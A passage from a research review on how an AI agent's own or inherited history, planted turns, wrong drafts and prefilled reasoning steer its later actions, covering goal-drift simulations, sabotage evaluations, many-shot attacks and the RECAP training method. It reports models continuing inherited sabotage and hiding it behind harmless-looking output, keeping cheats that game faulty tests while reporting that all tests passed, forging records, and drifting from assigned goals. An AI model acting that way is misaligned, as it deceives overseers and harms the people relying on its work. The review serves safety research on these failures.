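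In other takeovers, the effect of the inherited history went beyond leftover stocks. Qwen3-235B's only goal was profit, but after inheriting the 30 steps of drift, it described a clean-energy holding as reinforcing "our commitment to sustainability". It had apparently adopted GPT-4o-mini's purpose along with its portfolio. Repetition may not fully explain this, because GPT-4o-mini explains its choices as it drifts and the simulation sends messages praising an agent once it has drifted. Every model also inherited the same 30-step log. The ten seeds vary only what happens after the takeover, so a different log might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

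### When the history is the agent's own

In the test on a model's own history, the agent first pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to emissions without telling the agent, which made it look as if the agent had ignored its instructions from the start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking concluded that it had, saying "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It was wrong about its past, but the mistake led it to pursue the current goal. Without thinking, the same model kept buying for profit.

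Menon and colleagues expected models to stick especially closely to their own messages, because earlier research suggests that models can recognize and favour text they wrote. The results are inconclusive. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking followed GPT-4o-mini's course but abandoned its own, which seems to contradict this expectation. However, its own history was only half as long, and the first 15 steps had already filled the context with messages in favour of cutting emissions before that became its goal.

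GPT-5-mini did well in most of the trading tests, but it drifted in a coding test. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave it and two other models twelve coding requests in a row, with a standing rule in the system prompt and code comments that argued against the rule. They ran each condition ten times. When the rule favoured speed and the comments appealed to security, GPT-5-mini drifted steadily and broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the rule favoured security and the comments appealed to speed.

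This result fits the planted-turn experiments by Camassa and Shiller, where some models followed instructions much less often when the instructions conflicted with their trained values. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of history, because the agent sees both more comments and more of its own rule-breaking code as the session goes on, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

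### A hospital queue is easier to put right

Menon and colleagues repeated the main tests in a simulated emergency room, with five seeds instead of ten. The agent orders a queue of patients, and its system prompt tells it to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition. Messages about deaths and bad publicity push it to go by medical need instead. Drift is the number of wrongly ordered pairs divided by the largest number possible.

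Inherited drift was much weaker in the emergency room. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. In the version with a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking drifted under pressure in the emergency room even without an inherited history.

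Menon and colleagues suggest that the better recoveries may be due to the simpler task, differences in simulation length, or the models' own values. Another likely reason is that past mistakes don't last as long in a queue. The agent can reorder the patients at every step, and doctors keep removing some of them, while a bad investment stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. Low drift is also not obviously good conduct here, since it means putting insured patients ahead of sicker ones.

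### Separating the log from the work it left behind

A trading agent inherits both a transcript and a portfolio, so the takeover tests can't show which of them holds it back. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for coding agents. A weaker model began to fix a software problem, and a stronger model from the same company took over partway through. The stronger model always received the edited files, along with the full history, a summary of it, or only a note that an earlier agent had worked on the task. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over seven handover points.

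| What the successor received | Claude Opus 4.7 after Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol after GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Files and full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Files and the weaker model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| *Stronger model working alone* | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| *Weaker model working alone* | 60.7% | 58.7% |

In the GPT pair, the stronger model scored 16.2 points lower when it took over with the full history than when it did the whole job. Removing the history recovered 12.2 of those points, so most of the harm came from the history rather than the files. In the Claude pair, removing the history recovered only 3.2 of the 10.0 points lost.

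Replacing the full history with a much shorter summary hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas removing the history helped a great deal. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the history harms that model. Luna's earlier conclusions about the task probably mattered more.

The history helped when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku 4.5, taking over from Opus 4.7, solved 65.6% of the problems with the history and 60.9% without it. Luna, taking over from Sol, solved 81.0% with the history and 75.4% without it. A model trained to disregard inherited histories would lose this benefit. The weaker models in this study were working towards the right goal but less well, so these results concern how an agent inherits poor judgement and do not directly measure goal drift.

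### Harmful histories and a request for consistency

Models ought to find it easier to abandon a harmful course of action than an unprofitable one, because safety training opposes harm. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 short scenarios from ten fields, including healthcare, finance and academic integrity. In each scenario, the model reads that it has already taken three harmful actions and must choose the next from four options. The two safe options are to report the problem or pause for a review, and the other two are to continue the harmful course or make it worse. In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam and studied from it, and must decide whether to keep using it.

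Each model answered under two system prompts. One was neutral, while the other added a sentence that required the model to stay consistent with the strategy in its history. Rodríguez Salgado disabled reasoning wherever the provider allowed it. These are the shares of scenarios in which some of the models chose a harmful action:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt requiring consistency |
|---|---|---|
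| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The harmful choices often went further than continuing the earlier course of action. In a scenario about a student who had thrown out inconvenient survey answers, 13 models chose a harmful action under the consistency prompt. Nine of them, including all four leading Anthropic and OpenAI models, picked the worst option, forging a record to make it look as if the student had planned the exclusions from the start.

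The added sentence does not cause this by itself. When the three earlier actions were safe, it led to harmful choices in at most 8% of scenarios for each of the 17 models. The order of the options wasn't responsible either, because shuffling them changed the rates under the consistency prompt by no more than seven percentage points in the five models tested. The four leading Anthropic and OpenAI models often chose harm only when they had both a harmful history and an instruction to follow it. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they asked models to continue in the manner of reckless advice. A model that continued under the consistency prompt was also obeying its system prompt, whereas a trading agent that drifts is acting against its goal.

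The neutral prompt is therefore the better test of whether history alone steers a model. A harmful history had no visible effect on the four leading Anthropic and OpenAI models under this prompt. The result is less clear for Gemini and DeepSeek. Rodríguez Salgado did not run the neutral prompt with a safe history, so Gemini's 76% has no baseline, and this rate fell to 47% when the options were shuffled.

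Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the smaller siblings' choices barely changed because larger models are better at learning from demonstrations, which also makes them better at extending a harmful pattern. But the smaller models may simply have given the added sentence less weight. The safe-history control can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that ignores the sentence also makes safe choices there. Testing a harmless pattern that the model would not otherwise follow would distinguish them. In a scenario about hiding a disease outbreak, however, 16 of the 17 models, including the smaller Haiku 4.5, chose a harmful action under the consistency prompt.

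Rodríguez Salgado also varied how many of the three earlier actions were harmful, while keeping the consistency prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% harmful choices with no harmful earlier actions to 100% with one. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one but reached 76% with two. The harmful actions always came last, so these thresholds may partly reflect how recent the harmful actions were. Dai and Patel found that reordering the examples in a context can change compliance a great deal.

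Differences between similar models deserve little weight. With three harmful actions, Opus 4.7 chose harm in 91% of scenarios in the main experiment but about 70% in this one, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 22% to 5%. Each model answered each scenario only once per condition. This variation is far too small to explain the contrast between 0% and more than 90%. That contrast might not hold in real agent logs, though, because the histories were three short sentences that Rodríguez Salgado wrote by hand.

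### Inherited sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used histories that look much more like real agent work. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tests how models behave as agents doing safety research inside an AI company, where sabotage could make later models less safe. UK AISI had a separate model write records of an agent sabotaging its task, including the agent's reasoning, then cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own history. AI graders, with human review, judged whether the tested model exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

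In the full report of that title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. When the history already contained sabotage, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7 in none. The researchers also gave the models chances to sabotage research without such a history and found no instance of sabotage. Evidently, an inherited history can sometimes lead a model to act in ways it does not on its own.

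Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's output did not match its reasoning 65% of the time, and presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know the cause. These percentages cover only the small share of runs in which a model continued the sabotage.

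The Institute urges caution about all of these rates. When asked, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.7 raised this suspicion unprompted notably often, which makes its 0% the hardest result to interpret. The models rarely noticed that someone else had written their history. The scenarios cover only a narrow range of misconduct, and agents may never encounter such histories in practice. It is also unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it.

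### What the three designs measure

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 appear in both tests of harmful conduct. In *History Anchors*, Sonnet 4.6 continued the harmful conduct in 0% of scenarios with a neutral prompt and 98% with the consistency prompt. In the Institute's test, it did so in 4% of the sabotage cases. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.7 were 0%, 91% and 0%. The tests therefore roughly agree when nothing in the prompt endorses the history, though their methods differ greatly. Models in *History Anchors* chose from a list that included safe options, mostly without reasoning, while those in the Institute's test had to recognize the sabotage in a long record and work out what to do about it.

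In the trading test, the system prompt contradicts the agent's history, but the agent keeps receiving emails in favor of the old course and must act deliberately to repair the damage. An agent can understand its goal perfectly and still score badly because it leaves old investments alone. A test with a single choice between four options would not reveal that error.

The tests also define failure differently. The trading score measures the state the agent leaves behind, *History Anchors* counts harmful choices, and the Institute's rate counts only active continuation. An agent that quietly stops the sabotage but leaves earlier damage in place would do well on the Institute's measure but would still count as having drifted on the trading test. So a rate of 7% in one test does not mean less steering than a drift score of 0.5 in another.

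### Seeing a problem and leaving it in place

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, November 2026) sets a stricter standard. In its takeover tasks, a model inherits work from a weaker one that has already cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. The new model passes only if it checks that work, repairs it, tells the team and makes no false claims. The researchers ran each of the 30 tasks three times and scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone.

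The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 97% of these tasks when they started the work themselves and 81% when they took it over. When taking over work, Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 89%, GPT-6 Astra 84%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. All five scored 100% on separate tests of reporting a teammate's misconduct. Inherited misconduct therefore remains a problem for models that handle the same kind of misconduct well when they witness it.

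Most of the failures were in coding, where these models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the final code still contained the cheat, often even though the model had noticed it. In one task, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the test failing.

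Wu and colleagues then showed the successor an exact list of its predecessor's changes. When the predecessor had edited a test file, the edit survived in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without the list. When it had written special code to satisfy a faulty test, the code survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the list. A model may undo a test edit more readily because the rules plainly forbid such edits, whereas removing the special code means handing over work that fails a test.

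## Does reasoning before acting protect a model from its history?

In the trading takeovers, turning on a model's reasoning mode usually reduced inherited drift, although some agents identified the right goal in their reasoning and still had trouble pursuing it. In other experiments, reasoning completely removed the effect of a bad history in one task but left much of it in another. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the model has to work through the faulty material or can ignore it.

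### Reasoning mode and reasoning training

Reasoning mode and the training that taught a model to reason can each affect how it handles its history. We can isolate the effect of the mode by running the same weights with reasoning on and off. Isolating the effect of the training requires checkpoints from before and after it, both run with reasoning off. Running both checkpoints with reasoning on would test whether the training also improved the reasoning itself.

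Most public evidence comes from comparing models with reasoning turned on and off. These comparisons are a fair test of the reasoning mode, but only in models already trained to reason, so the gains may depend on that training.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

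If a model is right with probability $p$ at every step, its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. This falls to 50% after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps, or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy. In the experiment, however, accuracy declined as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

The decline could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn on whether the model updated the total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

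Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at continuing whatever is in their context, which would also fit the steeper many-shot slopes of the larger Claude models.

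With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The same weights did show self-conditioning with reasoning off, so reasoning training alone was not enough to prevent it.

Asking a model to reason was less effective. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still made more mistakes after a history of mistakes. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning from the history, these models copied the pattern of bare answers and stopped reasoning, despite the instruction. The Qwen3 models, whose training had prepared them for a history without reasoning, kept reasoning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because the models come from different families. Their histories also differed, since Gemma 3's included its earlier reasoning when it did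 reason, and Qwen3's did not.

Telling the models to recheck the previous total before each step did not solve the problem either. It helped Gemma at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. For models without reasoning, removing old turns from the context worked better.

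The sums are artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which steps in such tasks were mistakes.

### One wrong number in the log

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up, looked more closely at how a single error persists. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time and had to begin each answer with the number of records processed so far. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

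Serval then changed one number in the model's earlier answers to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, which was arguably correct because the task told it to carry the count forward. When a line stating the correct count preceded every new record, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

A harder test added irrelevant text before every record, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. Adding the correct count as well prevented every error, but adding neutral text of the same length instead left errors in 19 runs. A single correction after the first error did not reliably keep the count right. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight stayed right for at least five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

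In these experiments, a correct statement just before the answer could outweigh a long history, provided that it appeared every time. A reasoning model might write such a statement for itself, but the experiments don't test reasoning. The model would also have to get the statement right, whereas Serval supplied the true count.

### The planted-turn test with reasoning switched on

Camassa and Shiller ran two of their models both with and without reasoning. They scored only the final answer and again averaged over all history lengths.

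| Instruction-following rate | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, fixed-output | 17% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2, task-based | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, fixed-output | 2% | 68% |
| Hermes-4 70B, task-based | 4% | 60% |

These gains are far larger than the gain from DPO in the Olmo comparison. Hermes-4 is the cleaner comparison, because anyone can download its weights and confirm that only the mode changed. GPT-5.2's baseline is also uncertain, because the main results list it as 10%, not 17%, in the fixed-output conditions without reasoning. The gain is large with either baseline.

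Reasoning delayed the drop in Hermes's instruction-following rate but did not prevent it. The rate was below 50% after one planted turn without reasoning, whereas with reasoning it took 31 turns to fall to 50% or lower in the fixed-output conditions and 22 in the task-based ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning stayed above 50% through all 50 turns tested, but many agents work for longer than that.

In three published traces, Hermes fails in different ways. In the Russian test described earlier, its reasoning was that the user had probably meant French. In another conversation, the user had asked for the sentence "I hate being helpful", but the eight earlier replies said the opposite. Hermes's reasoning mentioned the mismatch, explained it with a made-up limitation (the assistant must be "programmed to avoid negative statements"), and led to another reply that followed the same pattern.

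In the remaining trace, the instruction was to answer "USA", but eight earlier replies said "EU". Hermes reasoned that those replies were a mistake and that "from now on, every answer should be 'USA'", but still answered "EU". Better judgement might have helped in the first two cases, where the history misled the reasoning, but here the reasoning was right and the answer contradicted it. The traces are illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

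### More reasoning under attack

OpenAI had tested how reasoning affects many-shot attacks more than a year earlier, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The tests used o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers gave the models arithmetic and mathematics problems along with many examples of wrong answers, such as the correct answer plus one. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended towards zero as the model spent more computation on reasoning.

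A small increase in reasoning can at first make a model more likely to follow bad examples. When the examples multiplied the correct answer by seven, models that reasoned slightly more gave the attacker's answer more often than models that reasoned very little, apparently because the latter could not work out the pattern.

The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests, and up to 25% of the time on a reworded set. More reasoning had no clear benefit. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because it was often debatable whether an answer broke the rules. They also found that attackers could sometimes get a model to reason less, which weakened its defence, especially in o1-mini.

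This experiment is only indirect evidence about how an agent's own history affects it. In the mathematics tasks, the examples were in a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, but nothing marks off an agent's earlier mistakes from its good work.

Later studies of open models broadly agree about the limits. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored unrelated instructions planted in its data about 75% of the time, up from about 35%, but refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues note that their prompts told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, so longer reasoning gave them more chance to notice and apply that rule. The shortest setting cut reasoning off partway, so it isn't equivalent to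 turning reasoning off.

Judging the reasoning instead of the final answer reversed the result. For a version of Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the share of runs whose reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. This matters for agents that call tools while they reason, or that keep their reasoning in the context and reread it later.

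In some small models, reasoning lowers safety. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a safety score of 52.0% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 75.6% without it. Adding examples to the defensive prompts lowered the scores of reasoning models further. Qwen3-8B is also one of the models in which reasoning stopped self-conditioning on sums, so reasoning can help a model with one kind of context and hurt it with another.

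### Reasoning models still follow wrong drafts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that reasoning before acting does not always protect a model from its history. They gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight datasets, either alone or with one or two failed drafts, and told the models to verify each draft before solving the problem. The largest set of puzzles was the Game of 24, where the player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

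| Game of 24 accuracy | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% |

Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition mathematics. Stronger models lost less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of the four sets and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4, though each set had only 10 to 21 problems.

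The new solutions also resembled the wrong drafts in structure. Cheng and colleagues represented each Game of 24 solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. A model's solutions were closer to a draft when the model had read that draft first than when it had worked without one. This remained true when the model was told that the draft was wrong.

Recognizing the error did not always restore accuracy either. When their own checks correctly rejected the draft, Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered most or all of their usual accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from one round to the next.

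Reasoning protected Qwen3 from a history of wrong sums because the history contained only bare numbers, and the models' reasoning did not refer back to them. It did not protect the models from wrong drafts, because each draft contained a plausible line of argument and the instruction to verify it made the models work through that argument. Agents' histories often resemble the drafts more than the sums, because they contain plans and explanations that the agent can't ignore. Cheng and colleagues did not run the same models with reasoning off, so reasoning may have reduced the damage without removing it.

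Reasoning also helps newer models unevenly. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, compares five model families with reasoning on and off. Reasoning generally helped models remember details and carry out instructions, but it hardly helped them hold back from an action, as an agent with a bad habit needs to do. On a dimension where models drifted because of their own replies, Qwen 3.6 Plus with reasoning on scored 57.4 when its history included those replies and 70.5 when it contained only the user's messages. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 73 in both cases.

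### What reasoning training does to the weights

If reasoning training taught models to rely less on their history in general, some of the benefit should remain when reasoning is turned off, but there is little sign of this. Qwen3 still showed self-conditioning, Hermes followed its instructions in 2% to 4% of trials, and RLVR did not increase Olmo's resistance to planted turns.

Those results don't include a before-and-after test of reasoning training, but a related experiment suggests the same thing. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, trained small models with RLVR and then gave them conversations that already contained wrong answers. Ordinary RLVR did not stop the models from repeating the mistakes. Models trained with RLVR on problems that came with planted errors did 43% to 60% better on such conversations than models trained with ordinary RLVR.

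*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70% of errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes in earlier replies. Its training method guides the model's answers in a long conversation with the answers the same model gives when it sees the complete problem in a single turn.

Cheng and colleagues tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to recover from wrong drafts. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. The model learned to check each draft, reuse it if it was right and otherwise start again without referring to it. On one mathematics set, accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. On the other three sets, it rose by only 2 to 7 points. The trained model also used correct drafts noticeably less well, although half of its training examples taught it to reuse them.

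### Why reasoning might help

One explanation is that reasoning can restate the instruction right before the answer. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes an instruction at the start of a conversation before it sees anything that conflicts with it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found that giving the prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests without reasoning and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length did not help. When models reasoned step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests, perhaps because they already restate the prompt.

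But those prompts contained no conflicting history, and restating an instruction is not enough. Hermes quoted the request for Russian more than once before it answered in French. In Serval's ledger, repeating the full rules before every record made the results worse, and each of the eight runs on the main machine failed to handle a duplicate record correctly within 25 steps. Long reasoning can also draw a model's attention away from an instruction. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that when reasoning made models worse at following instructions, they generally paid less attention to the instruction while writing the answer.

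Perhaps the reasoning helps simply by interrupting the pattern. If parts of the network copy whatever followed similar text earlier, a few hundred words of varied prose might weaken the match. The planted-turn experiments gave this idea some support, since most models found varied replies harder to copy than a fixed word. But neutral text did not help Serval's model, and Hermes still produced "EU" after a paragraph of reasoning. (Serval's neutral text was mostly dots, so it doesn't rule out an effect of varied prose.)

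Another of Camassa and Shiller's experiments bears on both ideas. Before the final question, they asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. This step added a restatement of the instruction and some new prose after the planted turns. In the fixed-output conditions, GPT-5.2's instruction-following rate rose from 10% to 33%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%. Sonnet had predicted that it would follow the instruction only 5% of the time. The conclusion of the added text may therefore matter more than its presence.

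That suggests reasoning may also help by letting the model apply policies it learned in training, such as which source to trust when two conflict. Zaremba and colleagues say that extra reasoning helps a model apply rules to unfamiliar cases, but only if it already knows the rules and can tell instructions from data. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most in models that are already robust, which fits this account. It also reports benefits in models trained without any reinforcement learning, so the relevant policies need not come from reasoning training.

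This last explanation fits the uneven results best. It would explain why reasoning helps when the rule is explicit and fails when Hermes treats the user's instruction as a mistake. But it can't explain the trace that ends in "EU", where the model applied the right policy and something else determined the output.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could use the planted-turn test to check whether reasoning helps through re-reading or interruption. They would turn reasoning off and add text to the user's final message, either the original instruction again or unrelated prose of the same length. If the repeated instruction recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, re-reading would be the better explanation, but if unrelated prose helped just as much, that would favour interruption. Putting the text in the user's message would avoid a prefill, though it might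 give the repeated instruction extra authority.

Testing for learned policies requires different checkpoints. Researchers could run the SFT, DPO and final versions of Olmo 3 Think with reasoning on, and record how often the reasoning mentions the original instruction and how often the answer follows it. If later versions mentioned the instruction no more often but followed it more, training would have changed how they resolve the conflict. Running the same checkpoints with reasoning off would show how much of the change doesn't depend on reasoning.

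## What happens when the reasoning itself has been prefilled?

Reasoning can help a model notice that its history is leading it astray, and it helped a great deal in the planted-turn experiments. But the model also produces its reasoning one token at a time, so if someone else has written the first part, the model may continue from it just as it would from a prefilled answer. Agents that reread their earlier reasoning can face this problem even without an attacker.

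### Inserted text passes for the model's own thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for short lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each of the 50 lists had one entry, here Einstein, that the models included over 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning stating a decision to leave that entry out. When the sentence gave a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 still included the entry 44% of the time, Qwen3-8B 14% and Qwen3-235B 7%. When the reason was hatred of humans, the figures were 26%, 8% and 8%, so an absurd reason worked about as well as a sensible one, or better.

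In a small comparison, the models treated the sentence differently depending on where it appeared. When it was in the user's message, they reasoned about what the user wanted, but when it was inside their reasoning, they turned it into "I should avoid Lincoln". No rule in these tasks forbids dropping a name from a list, so a sentence that went against a rule might have had less effect.

Models can often recognize bad reasoning that they nevertheless follow. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. When asked, most could tell that a piece of reasoning dealt with a different question. When the researchers inserted the same text into the models' own reasoning, scores fell sharply, and larger models often recovered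 less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant passages. Adding a phrase that prompted the model to think again improved recovery from wrong solutions considerably, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved without inserted text.

Expressing doubt seems to be part of how models recover. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models often return to a correct path after expressing doubt, and that rewording the reasoning in a way that suppresses these expressions lowers accuracy. If models can already doubt their reasoning but do so too rarely, training might get them to do so when it matters.

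### Training a model to override its own reasoning

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECAP, a training method developed at Meta. The researchers began by swapping reasoning between models. On 313 harmful requests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 gave safe answers 72% of the time, but only 35% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a 1.5B model's reasoning. The 32B model's reasoning raised the 1.5B model's rate from 14% to 51%. Qwen3-4B gave safe answers 95% of the time on its own, but 77% and 84% when it continued from the other two models' reasoning. Good borrowed reasoning also raised scores on mathematics, while bad borrowed reasoning mostly lowered them.

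RECAP puts such bad reasoning into training. Peng and colleagues trained R1-distilled versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 14B on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests came with 500 words of prefilled reasoning. The prefills for harmful requests came from a weakly aligned model and leaned towards complying, while those for harmless requests came from an overcautious model and leaned towards refusing.

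The model continues the reasoning and writes an answer. The reward depends only on the answer and is high for a safe reply to a harmful request or a helpful reply to a harmless one. Following the prefill therefore loses reward in both cases, and refusing every request loses reward on the harmless ones. The updates cover only what the model writes after the prefill, so it doesn't learn to produce the bad reasoning itself.

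The reinforcement learning algorithm, DAPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Once a model refuses a harmful request all 16 times, no answer stands out, and the algorithm discards the prompt. With a bad prefill, perhaps only four of the 16 attempts recover. Each of those then scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training strongly reinforces the rare recoveries. This gets around the difficulty that Qi and colleagues described for ordinary safety training, in which a model that always opens with a refusal never practises recovering.

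Peng and colleagues also trained two other versions of each model on the same prompts, one with SFT and one with DAPO but no prefills. The table gives the percentage of safe answers in the first three columns, helpful answers to harmless requests in the fourth, and correct answers in the fifth.

| Model and training | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, reasoning prefilled | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless requests | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
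|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| DAPO without prefills | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 14B, before | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| SFT | 85.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO without prefills | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 90.0 |

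Ordinary reinforcement learning (DAPO) accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement on prefilled reasoning in both models. The base models had weak safety training, so ordinary training could improve them a lot. Adding prefills during training accounts for the rest, and also helps on jailbreak prompts where the reasoning hasn't been altered. On the Llama model, it reverses the increase in refusals of harmless requests that DAPO alone caused.

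The mathematics scores show that the training did not harm mathematical ability, but some gain was to be expected because most of the training prompts were mathematics problems. RECAP scored only 1.4 and 1.2 points higher than DAPO alone. On AIME 2024, a harder competition set, the two RECAP models scored 70.0% and 86.7%, the same as before training.

### Repeated prefills and fully replaced reasoning

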